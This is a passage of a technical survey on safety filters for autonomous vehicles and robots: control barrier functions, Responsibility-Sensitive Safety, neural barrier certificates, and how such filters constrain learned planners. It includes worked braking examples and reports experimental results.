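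Ames and colleagues show how to add the machine's task to the same program as a second condition. This condition has a slack term that lets the program violate it for a penalty, while the safety condition has none. They describe an experiment with small wheeled robots in place of cars, in which a robot holds a set speed only to the extent that it can also stay in its lane and keep a fixed time gap to the robot in front.

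The condition above limits a rate of change, but a computer issues commands in steps. *Sample Efficient Certification of Discrete-Time Control Barrier Functions* (2025) uses the discrete-time version, in which the safety margin may shrink by at most a fixed fraction per step. For γ = 1 per second and 100 steps a second, that fraction is about one per cent.

### Braking for a fixed obstacle

For a car that drives straight at a fixed obstacle, the gap shrinks at the rate v and the speed changes at the rate u, the commanded acceleration. The brakes can deliver at most a. The spare distance is

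h = d − v²/(2a)

The gap contributes −v to dh/dt. The stopping distance v²/(2a) changes at the rate (v/a)·u, so in total dh/dt = −v − (v/a)·u. Here −v is L_f h and −v/a is L_g h. The CBF condition with α(h) = γ·h becomes

−v − (v/a)·u ≥ −γ·h

and solving for u gives the limit on the command:

u ≤ −a + a·γ·h/v

In this example, the car is travelling at 10 m/s and can brake at 5 m/s², so it needs 10 metres to stop. The value of γ is 1 per second, and the planner requests an acceleration of 1 m/s².

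At a gap of 30 metres, the spare distance is 20 metres and the limit is −5 + 5·20/10 = +5 m/s². The request is below that, so the filter passes it unchanged. At 15 metres, the spare distance is 5 metres and the limit is −2.5 m/s², so the car brakes at half its capacity instead of accelerating. At 10 metres, the spare distance is zero and the limit is −5 m/s², so the car brakes as hard as it can.

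The next table gives the filter's output in m/s² for the same speed and the same request, with three values of γ.

| Gap | γ = 0.5 | γ = 1 | γ = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 m | 0 | +1 | +1 |
| 22 m | −2 | +1 | +1 |
| 20 m | −2.5 | 0 | +1 |
| 15 m | −3.75 | −2.5 | +1 |
| 12 m | −4.5 | −4 | 0 |
| 10 m | −5 | −5 | −5 |

The last row is the same for every γ. At h = 0 the gap equals the stopping distance, so the barrier is the stopping envelope written as a function, and γ does not affect where its edge lies. It determines how early the filter begins to act before the edge. With γ = 1, the filter starts to trim the request at 22 metres, cancels it at 20 and brakes increasingly hard from there. With γ = 5, the output goes from zero to full braking over the last two metres before the edge, which the car covers in about a fifth of a second. With very large values, the filter behaves almost like the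 switching filter. Smaller values make the intervention gentler, but the car brakes earlier than necessary. With γ = 0.5, it is already braking at 22 metres, more than twice the distance it needs to stop.

The example leaves out a few things that a real filter needs. The model assumes the brakes respond instantly, so the stopping distance still has to account for the response time. Outside the safe set, the promised return to it fails. At a gap of 9 metres, for example, the limit is −5.5 m/s², which these brakes cannot deliver. When the car is stationary, v is zero and the command drops out of the condition, so the filter needs a separate rule that the car must not set off when there is no gap left, similar to the RSS rule for a stationary car. If the planner keeps requesting acceleration while there is still a gap, the car creeps closer, at roughly one metre per second when one metre remains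 and γ is 1.

### When the command drops out

The filter cannot limit the command if h is simply the gap, h = d, even though contact with the obstacle is what the engineer wants to prevent. The derivative is dh/dt = −v, which does not contain u, because a brake command changes the speed first and the gap only afterwards. L_g h is therefore zero, and the CBF condition becomes v ≤ γ·d, which does not depend on the command. With γ = 1, a speed of 10 m/s and a gap of 15 metres, the condition is true, so the filter lets the car accelerate. A moment later the speed is too high for the gap, and no command satisfies the condition.

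The relative degree of h is the number of times one has to differentiate it before the command appears. For h = d, it is two. Ames and colleagues point out that most safety constraints on robots have a relative degree above one, because the constraints concern positions and motors produce forces.

High-order CBFs solve this in stages. The version that Ames and colleagues present, the exponential CBF, first defines a second function from h and its rate of change:

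ν = dh/dt + p₁·h

If ν stays nonnegative, then dh/dt ≥ −p₁·h, so h also stays nonnegative by the argument already given. The rate of change of ν does contain the command, so the filter can keep ν nonnegative by enforcing dν/dt ≥ −p₂·ν. Both p₁ and p₂ must be positive, and h and ν must both start nonnegative. A relative degree of three requires another stage.

For the car, ν = p₁·d − v, and the limit on the command works out as

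u ≤ −(p₁ + p₂)·v + p₁·p₂·d

With both constants at 1, a speed of 10 m/s and a gap of 15 metres, the limit is −5 m/s². At 10 metres it is −10 m/s², twice what the brakes can do, although the construction still counts this state as safe. The derivation does not include the braking limit. Inside its safe set, the construction requires braking of at most p₁·v. For this to stay within 5 m/s² at speeds up to 20 m/s, p₁ must be no more than 0.25. The car must then stay at least four seconds of travel from the obstacle, which at 10 m/s is 40 metres, four times the actual stopping distance.

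High-order CBFs work better when the motors have spare force. Ames and colleagues use them for a two-legged robot walking across stepping stones, where missing a foothold by a few centimetres means a fall. The robot must land its foot on the stone at the end of each step, but a CBF can only constrain what the robot does at the present moment. They therefore require the swinging foot to stay inside one circle and outside another throughout the step, which guides it onto the stone. In simulation, the robot crosses stones at varying distances while both barrier functions stay above zero.

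### Building a barrier from a manoeuvre

Most of the difficulty in finding a CBF comes from the requirement that a command "within the machine's limits" satisfy the condition at every state. If the brakes had unlimited force, almost any reasonable h would meet the definition, because a strong enough command could always satisfy the condition. Real brakes are limited, so someone has to show that a feasible command exists at each of infinitely many states. This takes a few lines of algebra for a car on a straight line, but finding a suitable function at all is much harder for a car that also steers, on tyres that share their grip between braking and turning.

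Ames and colleagues describe a method that starts from an evading manoeuvre, such as hard braking or a swerve. Let ρ(x) measure how far the machine is from violating the constraint, for example the gap to the obstacle. (This ρ has nothing to do with the response time.) From the present state, the engineer calculates what would happen if the manoeuvre began now, and takes the worst moment:

h(x) = the smallest value of ρ along the path of the manoeuvre

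If h is zero or above, the manoeuvre would keep the machine safe. Under mild conditions this h is a CBF, and the manoeuvre provides the feasible command. While the machine carries out the manoeuvre, the smallest safety margin still ahead cannot shrink, so h does not fall. For a car that uses full braking as the manoeuvre, h is the smallest future gap, d − v²/(2a), which is the barrier in the worked example.

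The size of the safe set depends on the manoeuvre. If the manoeuvre is pure braking, a state counts as unsafe when the car can't stop in time, even if it could still swerve clear. The largest safe set comes from using the best possible manoeuvre at each state. Hamilton–Jacobi reachability can calculate this set by solving an equation on a grid of states. *Safety on the Fly* (Knoedler, So and colleagues, 2025) puts the limit of such grid methods at fewer than five state variables.

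The Robust Policy CBF calculates h while the machine is running. A policy is a rule that gives a command for each state, such as a manoeuvre, and its value function gives the worst constraint violation ahead from each state if the machine follows that policy. In every control cycle, the software simulates the chosen policy from the present state, finds the worst violation and passes the result to the quadratic program. If the machine, its limits or the expected disturbances change, the engineer changes the simulation without retraining anything.

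The simulation has to end at some point, but if it ends too early, the result is too optimistic. The car in the worked example takes two seconds to stop. After one second it has travelled 7.5 metres and is still moving at 5 m/s, so a one-second simulation misses the last 2.5 metres. Knoedler and colleagues prove that the shortened calculation is a valid CBF if the worst moment always falls within the simulated time. On a simulated Segway, five seconds were too few, and the filter did not prevent the machine from failing. Ten seconds were enough, and thirty gave no visibly different result.

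Simulating in time steps causes a less obvious error in the slopes of h. The filter needs these slopes as well as the value of h, for instance to account for how much farther the car would travel if it were slightly faster. If the software has to choose the worst moment from the time steps, the value is nearly right, but the slopes can be far off and jump whenever the worst moment moves to another step. Knoedler and colleagues fit a smooth curve through the steps and use the curve's worst point, which removes the error completely in their braking example.

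To allow for disturbances, the software repeats the simulation many times with randomly drawn ones and keeps the worst result. In the hardware test, a Crazyflie, a small quadcopter, had to follow random paths that led through a round obstacle. Knoedler and colleagues modelled it as a point that accelerates on command and treated the difference from the real quadcopter as a disturbance. A laptop ran 64 simulations of five seconds each and updated the filter 100 times a second. Over six paths the quadcopter never hit the obstacle. When the same filter assumed a perfect model, with no disturbances, the quadcopter collided every time. A small enough value of α could prevent these collisions, but that value is hard to know beforehand. The filter that included disturbances kept the quadcopter safe at every value they tried.

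Six paths around one obstacle are a small test, and a finite number of random disturbances may not include the worst one. In simulated laps with a one-fifth-scale car, the planner alone had a crash rate of 0.80. Adding a high-order CBF that ignored the command limits reduced the rate to 0.15, and adding the robust barrier instead reduced it to 0.09, so neither prevented every crash. Knoedler and colleagues also simulated an F-16 that has to avoid the ground, using sixteen state variables. *Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (2026) concerns CBFs on a real F-16, the VISTA test aircraft.

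### Barriers learned by neural networks

Another way to find a barrier is to train a neural network to represent one. Vertovec, Mathiesen and colleagues (2025) explain in *Scalable Verification of Neural Control Barrier Functions Using Linear Bound Propagation* that the search for sums of squares generally works only if the equations of motion and the barrier are polynomials. They write that neural networks can approximate barriers for a much wider range of machines, and that a larger network can represent a larger safe set.

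Their training procedure draws random states and labels each as safe or unsafe. In the first phase, the network learns to output positive values for safe states and negative values for unsafe ones. The second phase also penalizes the network at each sampled safe state where the CBF condition fails. Vertovec and colleagues call the process "somewhat heuristic". Training can also appear to succeed when it has failed. Knoedler and colleagues warn that simple training of this kind can produce a very small or empty safe set.

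A trained network is only a candidate barrier certificate, however low its training error. Training reduces the average penalty over the sampled states, but the invariance proof requires the condition to hold at every state. If the condition fails in a small region between samples, the filter can permit commands that take the machine out of the safe set there. So a separate program has to prove that the condition holds at every state, or find one where it fails.

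Earlier checkers gave the exact formulas to a solver for nonlinear arithmetic such as dReal, which becomes very slow as networks grow. Vertovec and colleagues replace the exact formulas with simpler bounds. They divide the state space into small pieces (triangles, if there are two state variables) and calculate linear upper and lower bounds on the network, its slopes and the machine's motion within each piece. The whole piece is proven if even the pessimistic bound satisfies the condition, and the candidate is not a valid CBF if even the optimistic bound violates it. Otherwise, the program splits the piece at its longest edge and checks the new pieces.

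On an older desktop computer, this check took 1.7 seconds for a network that dReal needed more than ten minutes to verify, and 5.8 seconds for one that took dReal half an hour. Two other networks took 25 and 145 seconds, and dReal did not finish verifying either in the time allowed. The slowest check took 36 minutes and covered more than three million pieces.

However, the machines in these tests had few state variables. They included a cart carrying a pole, which has four, and several systems with two. Describing a car and five other road users takes more than twenty, if each has a position and a speed in two directions, and the number of pieces can grow exponentially with the number of variables. Limits on the commands also make the check harder. In *Formal Verification of Control Lyapunov-Barrier Functions for Safe Stabilization with Bounded Controls* (2025), these limits added variables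 to the proof and lengthened the verification of two small examples.

When a check fails, the usual remedy is to add the failing state to the training data and retrain, sometimes for many rounds. *Set-Based Training of Neural Barrier Certificates for Safety Verification of Dynamical Systems* (2026) avoids these rounds by calculating the training error over whole sets of states instead of single points. If training converges, the certificate is guaranteed to be valid without a separate check. Training may still fail to converge, and the method is for the original kind of barrier certificate, which doesn't involve a choice of command.

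Much larger systems can be certified if they have a special structure. *Scalable Neural Safety Certification via Monotonicity* (Alavi, Zamani and Jafarpour, 2026) certifies a network of oscillators with 13,659 state variables and a traffic network with 1,000, where competing methods failed to converge or ran out of memory. The method needs a monotone system, in which raising any state variable or input never lowers any state variable at the next step. Raising a variable must also never move the system out of the unsafe set. Under these conditions, a system is safe exactly when it has a monotone certificate, and a limited number of checks at the edges of cells can replace checking the whole space. Under mild assumptions, the number of simulations required grows in proportion to the number of variables.

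The car in the braking example fits this description if one measures its position along the road instead of the gap. Starting farther forward, driving faster or accelerating harder never leaves it farther back, and every position beyond the obstacle's near edge counts as unsafe. Steering does not fit, because turning further left may take the car clear of one obstacle and into another. Alavi and colleagues note that one can embed any system in a larger monotone one, so the method often extends to such cases. However, the systems they certify at this scale are networks of traffic flow and oscillators, not single vehicles steering around other road users.

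## How are the limits placed around a learned planner, and what do they cost?

A stopping envelope or a CBF determines which commands are acceptable, but an engineer still has to decide where to put the check and what the machine does when the planner's command fails it. Four arrangements are common, and the braking car from the previous section shows how they differ. The car is driving at 10 m/s towards a fixed obstacle 15 metres ahead and can brake at 5 m/s², so it needs 10 metres to stop. Its learned planner wants to accelerate at 1 m/s².

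### One control cycle in each arrangement

Some planners propose several trajectories in each cycle and score them. A filter can remove the unsafe ones and let the planner choose among the rest, much as the dynamic window approach does with velocities. Suppose the candidates for the next second are to accelerate at 1 m/s², hold speed, brake at 2.5 m/s² or brake at 5 m/s². For each candidate, the filter adds the distance the car would cover in that second to the distance it would then need to stop. The total is 22.6 metres for accelerating and 20 metres for holding speed, so the filter rejects both. Braking at 2.5 m/s² takes 14.4 metres, which fits within the available distance.

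A real car never follows a trajectory exactly. Hsu and colleagues describe a method that calculates the possible deviations in advance and accepts only trajectories that can end in a full stop without a collision. If the planner produces only unsafe candidates, the car can continue along the trajectory it accepted one cycle earlier, since that one ended in a stop before the obstacle.

A CBF filter needs only one command from the planner and corrects it to the nearest safe one. With γ = 1, that means braking at 2.5 m/s². But the quadratic program that computes the correction can have no solution. Once the gap is shorter than the stopping distance, the brakes are too weak to meet the condition, and the solver reports failure instead of returning a command. Several obstacles together can have the same effect, even if the machine could avoid each of them alone. Vo (2026), in *Learned Control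 Barrier Function For Reactive Navigation in Unknown Environments*, names this as a known weakness of filters that impose many obstacle constraints directly. The engineer has to decide beforehand what the machine does when the solver fails. Full braking is the obvious choice for a car, but the invariance proof no longer covers it.

The simplex architecture switches to a simple, verified fallback controller instead of correcting the planner's command. Hsu and colleagues describe a version called model predictive shielding. In every cycle, the software simulates the planner's command for one cycle and the fallback after that, and checks that the machine reaches a state where it can remain safe, such as a standstill. If a cycle lasts 0.1 seconds, the accelerating car would need 11.2 metres to complete the cycle and then stop. It has 15 metres, so the command passes, although the other two filters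 would already be braking. At 10 m/s, this filter intervenes only when the gap falls below 11.2 metres, and then it brakes fully.

This arrangement always leaves the car a safe option as long as its model is right. The car executes a command only after the software confirms that the fallback would still work afterwards, so if a check fails, the car can still use the fallback from the previous cycle. However, none of these filters can prevent a collision if an object first appears 8 metres ahead. Full braking then reduces the impact speed from 10 to about 4.5 m/s.

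The fourth arrangement builds the constraint into training. *Collision Risk Estimation via Loss Prediction in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Xiong, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports that recent end-to-end planners, which turn sensor data directly into a trajectory, are trained with a penalty for plans that pass too close to other road users. The planner in the example brakes on its own if the training has worked; otherwise, its command to accelerate goes straight to the motor. The car doesn't check whether a safe option exists, so it doesn't react when there is none.

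A stricter version makes the quadratic program the last layer of the planner's network. Vo built one for a Clearpath Jackal, a small wheeled robot. In each cycle, the network reads the goal's direction, the robot's own motion and a short history of lidar points. It outputs a series of commands and two filter settings, which are the coefficient γ and the position of the point on the robot to which the constraint applies. The quadratic program then corrects the first command. The solver is differentiable, so the training software can trace an error in the corrected command back to the network's outputs and adjust them. Vo trained the network on human-driven examples and reports that it handled narrow passages and U-shaped obstacles better than filters with fixed settings.

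The drawback is that the network now tunes the filter meant to check it. The simple invariance proof holds when γ varies, as long as γ stays positive and bounded, but it doesn't cover moving the point, because that changes the function h itself. If the quadratic program has no solution, the robot still needs a separate rule for what to do.

### What the RSS library does and leaves undone

Intel's *ad-rss-lib Realization* shows how much extra work a filter requires in a real car. The library pairs the car with each object on its list and checks every pair separately. The car in the RSS example drives at 20 m/s and needs a gap of 22.0 metres to the car ahead. Suppose the gap has shrunk to 20 metres, another driver is following too closely, and a third car is in the next lane with enough room to the side.

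For the car ahead, the library requires braking of at least 6 m/s² after the response time. It requires no response to the car in the next lane, or to the car behind, whose driver must keep the gap between the two cars. The library then keeps the most severe response in each direction (along the lane, left and right), and the planner can still brake harder than the minimum.

The calculation also needs a simplified road. In a half-circle bend with an inner radius of 50 metres, the inner edge of a four-metre lane is 157.1 metres long and the outer edge is 169.7 metres, so the distance between two cars depends on where in the lane it is measured. The library merges the lanes relevant to a pair of vehicles into one straight area and uses the extreme positions each vehicle could have in it. Intel compares this to enlarging the vehicles' boxes and acknowledges that it may make the car drive more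 cautiously.

Besides the object list, the integrator (the company that builds the library into a car) has to supply the parameters. It also has to specify whether each pair of vehicles shares a road, is travelling in opposite directions or will meet at an intersection, and who has priority there. Working this out usually requires a map. The integrator then has to convert the limits from the simplified road back to the real one and enforce them. A car that follows a bend perfectly has no sideways acceleration in lane coordinates, but its tyres still have to produce sideways acceleration on the real road. Software that treated the two accelerations as the same could prevent the car from steering round the bend.

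The library never initiates a swerve because it has no representation of free road space and cannot check whether the car would hit something or leave the road. At intersections, if a car without priority could have stopped but drives on, the library does not make the car with priority brake. Intel, the library's developer, states that the current version cannot handle such behaviour. Intel also says that Baidu's Apollo driving platform already uses the library. The documentation describes the library as intended for research.

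### Collisions and task success in experiments

*Safety Considerations in Deep Control Policies with Safety Barrier Certificates Under Uncertainty* (Hirshberg, Vemprala and Kapoor, 2020), an early study from Microsoft, tested a barrier filter around learned planners in simulated drone races. Two planners had learned to fly through gates by imitating example flights, and a separate network estimated the next gate's position from the camera image. The filter allowed for errors in that estimate by treating the gate as occupying every position within the expected error. At each of four difficulty levels, the drones flew three laps on each of ten tracks, and a trial counted as safe only if the drone hit nothing in all three laps.

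On the hardest tracks, the planners' safety dropped sharply without the filter and more slowly with it, and was best when the filter allowed for position error. The share of gates passed was about the same with and without the filter. But on one hard track, the drone with no filter hit the second gate, the drone whose filter had no error margin hit the fourth, and the drone whose filter had the margin avoided a crash by flying off the track. Drones that started close to a gatepost usually hit it regardless of the filter. Hirshberg and colleagues suspect that the position error exceeded the assumed worst case.

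Tests on simulated roads produced clearer results. *A Real-Time Control Barrier Function-Based Safety Filter for Motion Planning* (2025) puts a CBF filter around a driving planner that had received too little reinforcement learning (training by trial and error). In four traffic scenarios, with five 30-second runs each, the planner alone caused an average of 28.6, 26.2, 11.0 and 7.0 collisions, and with the filter there were none. *Sampling-Based Safety Filter with Probabilistic Restrictiveness Guarantee* (2026) reports a similar test at an intersection without traffic lights. Out of 100 cases, the controller alone had collisions in 4 with three vehicles, 12 with four and 15 with five. The filter prevented all of them but also intervened in some cases that would have ended without a collision. Both tests are small, and the undertrained planner in the first makes the filter look especially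 useful.

Xiong and colleagues tested UniAD, an end-to-end driving planner, in a simulator that stages dangerous situations from real recordings. They added a monitor, a small network that predicts from UniAD's internal data whether its current plan will lead to a collision. When the predicted risk passed a threshold, the car braked to a stop and stayed there for the rest of the run. Across 1,000 runs, the monitor reduced the collision rate from 63.9 to 23.7 per cent. A hand-written rule that compared UniAD's plan with its own predictions of other road users' paths reduced the rate to 33.3 per cent.

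The rule was about as good as the monitor for stationary obstacles and vehicles approaching from the side. For oncoming vehicles, the rule lowered the collision rate only from 85.2 to 81.6 per cent, while the monitor lowered it to 55.6 per cent. Neither version comes with a proof, and both use UniAD's own perception. On recordings of ordinary driving, collisions with objects that the planner had not detected made up 10.6 to 20.7 per cent of collisions across four planners. The simulator could not measure how often the brakes would interrupt a normal journey. At a threshold that caught half of the colliding plans in the ordinary recordings, 37 to 54 per cent of the alarms were false, depending on the planner.

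The largest recent test on robot arms uses π0.5, a foundation model that turns camera images and a written instruction into movements. *VLPSA* (Wilkinson, Fourney and colleagues, 2026) adds a CBF filter that protects the whole arm and whatever it is holding, without retraining π0.5. Depth sensors supply a map of occupied space, and the software solves Poisson's equation on this map to get a smooth function that is zero on every obstacle surface and positive in free space. The software evaluates this function at hundreds of points on the arm and the held object, and each point adds a linear condition to the quadratic program that limits the joint speeds.

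The simulated benchmark had 1,600 episodes with obstacles near the target or along the way. The filter reduced collisions from 76.9 to 8.8 per cent of episodes and slightly raised task success, partly because some of the collisions it prevented would have ended the episode. When the filter did not account for the held object, the collision rate was 23.3 per cent. Some collisions remained because the sensors had never detected the obstacle, or because the object slipped in the gripper.

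In *Towards General Language-Conditioned Latent Safety Filters*, Tabbara, Yang and Sibai (2026) obtained a worse trade-off with a filter that is a trained network. The user writes a constraint such as "avoid the milk box", and the network estimates whether the proposed movement will violate it. If it predicts a violation, the software tries other movements and picks the closest one that the network rates as safe. The ratings are not guaranteed to be correct. The table gives results for the version that receives the exact positions of all objects.

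| Test | Collisions, no filter | Collisions, filter | Success, no filter | Success, filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wilkinson and colleagues, all tasks | 76.9% | 8.8% | 49.1% | 55.5% |
| Same, tasks with several steps | 83.0% | 6.0% | 39.5% | 53.0% |
| Same, tasks with varied target objects | 73.2% | 5.8% | 49.5% | 39.0% |
| Tabbara and colleagues, moving a block | 76% | 46% | 100% | 60% |
| Same, wiping a table | 84% | 48% | 62% | 9% |

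Tabbara and colleagues also found that the filter overrode 8.8 per cent of steps when the robot moved a block and 19.4 per cent when it wiped a table. When the filter had to work from camera images in the block task, it overrode about twice as many steps (18.4 per cent), yet the collision rate stayed at 46 per cent and the success rate fell to 40 per cent. Using a general-purpose model to recognise the danger would not have solved the problem either, because the best of the eleven vision-language models they tested detected only 56.4 per cent of violations in still images.

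### Over-caution and deadlock

Hsu and colleagues recall early self-driving prototypes that took the exit because they could not find a gap that they classified as safe for merging onto a moderately busy motorway. A filter causes such behaviour when its safe set is much smaller than the true safe set. For example, the filter by Tabbara and colleagues is supposed to block contact only with objects named in the constraint, but when the researchers steered the robot towards an object it was allowed to touch, the robot reached it in just 74 per cent of runs.

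Better modelling can recover some of the lost room. Wilkinson and colleagues found that part of the problem was the map's resolution. A coarse cell counts as occupied if any part of it contains an obstacle, so a gap that the arm would fit through can appear closed. Mapping the whole workspace with one-centimetre cells took 262 milliseconds per update, too slow when a person is moving nearby. They therefore combined a three-centimetre map of the workspace with a one-centimetre map of the area around the task. A movement only has to be safe according to one of the two maps, and an update takes 8.5 milliseconds.

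Deadlock is harder to fix because the filter may be working correctly. The planner requests a movement, the filter blocks it, and the planner requests it again in the next cycle. Wilkinson and colleagues saw this when the filter had pushed the arm off its path and π0.5 then tried to pick up an object that the filter did not allow it to touch. Other tasks failed because getting around an obstacle required a longer plan than π0.5 makes. Adjusting γ will not help in those cases, because the robot needs a different plan.

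Intel says the planner should find the way out, because it has more information about the surroundings than the RSS library and can choose any manoeuvre within the library's limits. But this works only if the planner reacts to being blocked, and a network that receives only camera images may not detect that the filter has changed its command. Wilkinson and colleagues suggest combining the learned plan with model predictive control, which optimises the movement over the next few seconds, or bringing the safety constraint into the learned part earlier.

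### Planners trained without the filter, and planners trained with it

In theory, a perfect filter does not reduce the performance that a safe planner can achieve. Hsu and colleagues state that if a filter blocks only commands that would take the machine out of the largest possible safe set, the best planner for the filtered machine performs as well as any safe planner could. But a planner that learned from examples recorded without a filter may not be that best planner, and it may do badly once the filter starts to change its commands.

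*From Demonstrations to Safe Deployment* (Römer, Balletshofer and colleagues, 2025) measured how much a safety filter can reduce the success of diffusion policies, planners that turn random noise step by step into a movement resembling the training examples. In three simulated tasks with a ball moving across the table, the planner succeeded in 70 per cent of attempts without a filter and 4 per cent with a CBF filter. The filter pushed the arm sideways, away from the ball and into positions absent from the training examples, and the planner rarely recovered.

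Their own filter changes only the arm's speed. It calculates a smooth trajectory through the planner's next few movements and checks up to a thousand times a second whether the arm could still brake along this path before anything could reach it. If the check fails, the arm carries out the last braking manoeuvre that passed. The arm never leaves the planned path, and the planner's input contains no speeds, so slowing or stopping the arm does not give the planner unusual input. With this filter, the success rate in simulated tasks was 69 per cent when no contact was allowed and 72 per cent when gentle contact was allowed.

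A real arm then sorted blocks next to a person, took blocks from a hand and fed a printed face. The planners succeeded in 79 per cent of runs without the filter and 80 per cent with it. In the sorting task, the success rate was only 43 per cent with a CBF filter, compared with 80 per cent with braking along the path.

These results seem to contradict those of Wilkinson and colleagues, whose CBF filter raised the success rate. Part of the difference probably lies in how the filters use the plan. Wilkinson and colleagues treat each series of movements from π0.5 as a path and steer the arm back to it after an evasion, because filtering each movement separately can carry the arm further and further from the plan. The obstacles differ too. An arm that can only brake can wait for a moving ball or hand to get out of the way, but it will never get past a box that stands permanently on the planned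 path. Römer and colleagues leave such permanent obstacles to future work on replanning.

Training the planner with the filter in place avoids the unfamiliar positions but creates a different risk. Hsu and colleagues see it as an advantage that the planner no longer has to keep the machine safe. But a planner trained this way never collides with anything during training, which does little to teach it to avoid collisions. It might drive at every obstacle and leave the braking to the filter. The filter would then be the car's only layer of protection, where its designers may have counted on two, and it fails when perception misses an object.

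A planner can depend on its filter even without such training. In the real-robot tests by Römer and colleagues, the planners never violated the safety constraints with the filter on, but with it off they did so in 56 per cent of time steps and at least once in every run. The success rates showed almost none of this difference. A developer can detect the dependence by running the planner in simulation with the filter off, and by checking after every retraining how often the filter intervenes.

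Hirshberg and colleagues suggest using their filter during training to balance safety and performance beforehand. Whether the planner learns to request safe commands or to rely on the filter is likely to depend on how the training error is calculated. An error based only on the filtered command doesn't penalise unsafe requests. Adding a penalty for the difference between the requested and filtered commands encourages the planner to make safe requests.

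## What is guaranteed, and on which assumptions?

A planner that relies on its filter to brake is only as safe as the filter's guarantee. For both CBFs and RSS, that guarantee is a theorem, so it holds only when the theorem's assumptions are met.

### The two theorems

*Guaranteeing Safety of Learned Perception Modules via Measurement-Robust Control Barrier Functions* (Dean, Taylor and colleagues, 2020) states the CBF theorem for a safe set defined as all states with h ≥ 0. If h is a CBF and the controller's command meets the CBF condition at every state in the set, a machine that starts in the set stays in it. The command must also be locally Lipschitz, which means that a small change in the state changes the command by at most a proportionate amount. Otherwise, the equations of motion might not have a unique solution. *Safety Under State Uncertainty* (2025) gives a stronger version, in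 which a machine that starts outside the set also approaches it if the command meets the condition there too.

The theorem guarantees that the set is invariant, which does not by itself rule out collisions. According to *On the Properties of Optimal-Decay Control Barrier Functions* (2025), an invariant set is safe only if it also lies inside the safety constraint, the set of states that the engineer allows. This is easy to check for the braking car, because a spare distance of zero or more implies a gap of zero or more. With a badly chosen h, the filter could keep a robot inside an invariant set that includes contact with a wall.

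Hasuo proves the RSS theorem for two cars in one lane. If the gap exceeds the RSS distance and the rear car carries out the proper response from that moment, it stops without hitting the car in front. The proof assumes that the front car never brakes harder than a_max,brake. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues add the assumption that the front car never drives backwards. They also prove that no two cars collide on several lanes with the same geometry if all cars respond properly at all times.

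Hasuo compares these rules to contracts under which each car must behave responsibly and may assume that the others do too. An RSS rule therefore needs two proofs, one that the proper response avoids a collision and one that it meets the car's duties to others. A CBF needs a similar assumption when obstacles can move, namely a bound on their motion.

The RSS theorem guarantees only that a car that follows the rules will not cause a collision, so the car may still be in a collision that others cause. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues illustrate this with a car on a motorway that has other cars in front, behind and on both sides. If the others close in, no command can prevent a collision. A rule against getting into this position would be impractical because the position arises on every busy motorway with more than two lanes, and the car could obey the rule only by staying in the car park.

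### Safety as responsibility

The argument for this definition is that no car can rule out every collision, so a useful standard has to specify which behaviour by others a driver must be ready for. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues base their answer on the duty of care in tort law, which requires reasonable care from anyone whose actions could harm others. Under the full-compliance result, no collision can happen while everyone follows the rules, so after any collision somebody must have broken a rule. Hasuo sees this as a way to settle who is liable. He argues that vague liability exposes manufacturers to unpredictable claims and could hold back automated driving. He also mentions efforts to use RSS in standards, notably IEEE 2846.

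The definition also requires an RSS car to take evasive action when another car breaks the rules, even if the RSS car would not be to blame for the collision. The RSS car searches for a permitted path that avoids the collision, on the assumption that the other car will keep its current acceleration and, if it stops, stay stopped. If no such path exists, the RSS car is not required to take evasive action.

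Blame is harder to assign than one would expect from the theorem. Under RSS, it falls on whoever failed to respond at the moment when the situation became dangerous. *Self-Driving Vehicle Verification Towards a Benchmark* (2018) restates the definition with explicit delays and finds that the two cars can then have different "blame times" for the same accident. It is also not obvious that every accident has a blame time. Hasuo concedes that his proof of responsible behaviour is not strictly a theorem, because the five RSS principles are informal. *Algorithmic Ethics* (2021) makes a related objection. RSS permits assertive driving and forbids aggressive driving, but the difference depends on what a particular society accepts. The equations of RSS describe how cars move, but its rules lack a logical form from which one could derive their consequences. The paper proposes a logic of obligation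 and permission to provide that form.

The guarantee depends on the parameters as much as on the logic. Take the two cars from the RSS example, both driving at 20 m/s with the required gap of 22.0 metres. A child runs into the road and the leader brakes at 10 m/s², which its tyres allow, but the rule assumes at most 8 m/s². The follower can brake at no more than 6 m/s². It accelerates for half a second, as RSS permits, then brakes as hard as it can and hits the leader at about 7.7 m/s (28 km/h). Under RSS, the leader is responsible because it braked too hard.

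Few people would accept that verdict, and a higher limit on the leader's braking only replaces one problem with another, because it lengthens every gap on the road. The definition also doesn't limit how many collisions a blameless car may have. A car could follow every rule and still get hit more often than a human driver, for instance because it brakes where the drivers behind don't expect it. Graubohm and colleagues are therefore right to object that excluding responsibility differs from showing that the risk is acceptable. Responsibility is a sensible way to divide duties between road users, but a regulator would also want to know the collision rate.

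### What the theorems take for granted

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues distinguish functional safety, which concerns hardware faults and software bugs, from nominal safety, which concerns whether the car makes safe decisions when everything works. RSS deals with nominal safety. Even a system without faults must meet the assumptions in the table, most of which apply to both CBFs and RSS.

| Assumption | What it requires | What breaks it |
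|---|---|---|
| Correct start | The machine is in the safe set when the guarantee begins | A car cuts in too close, or the leader swerves and reveals a much slower car |
| Known dynamics | The machine moves as the equations predict | A heavy load, slope or tight bend missing from the model |
| Available braking | The brakes deliver at least the assumed rate | Overheated or wet brakes, worn tyres, ice |
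| Timely computation | The command takes effect within the response time | An overloaded computer or a slow radio link |
| A feasible command | At least one possible command meets all the conditions | Several obstacles at once, or command limits that the barrier ignores |
| Bounded behaviour of others | Others brake, accelerate and turn within the assumed limits | A leader hits a fallen boulder or slides backwards on ice |
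| Correct perception | The filter has the right objects, positions, speeds and classes | A missed object, a wrong distance, a wrong class |
| An unchanged constraint | The barrier or envelope keeps the same form and parameters | A new friction value, or a new class for a tracked object |

When one assumption fails, another can fail with it. If the computer is late, the car may leave the safe set, and the guarantee then loses its assumption that the car starts inside that set. Similarly, a feasible command may exist on a dry road but not on ice.

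Perception is the hardest of these assumptions to secure. The usual CBF filter needs the value and gradient of h everywhere, but real sensors have a limited range. In *Perception-Limited Smooth Safety Filtering*, Smaili and Berkane (2025) multiply the constraint by a smooth "gate" that is zero while h is large and rises to one near the boundary. They prove that the safe set remains invariant, which is possible because invariance depends on what happens at the boundary. However, the proof allows commands of any size, so a car with real brakes still has to see far enough ahead to stop. The proof also assumes that the sensors detect whatever is within range.

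### Friction, slope and brakes

In *Autonomous Vehicles Meet the Physical World*, Koopman, Osyk and Weast (2019) examine what the braking parameters of RSS mean on a real road. They discuss the difficulties frankly, although Intel, Weast's employer, supported the work.

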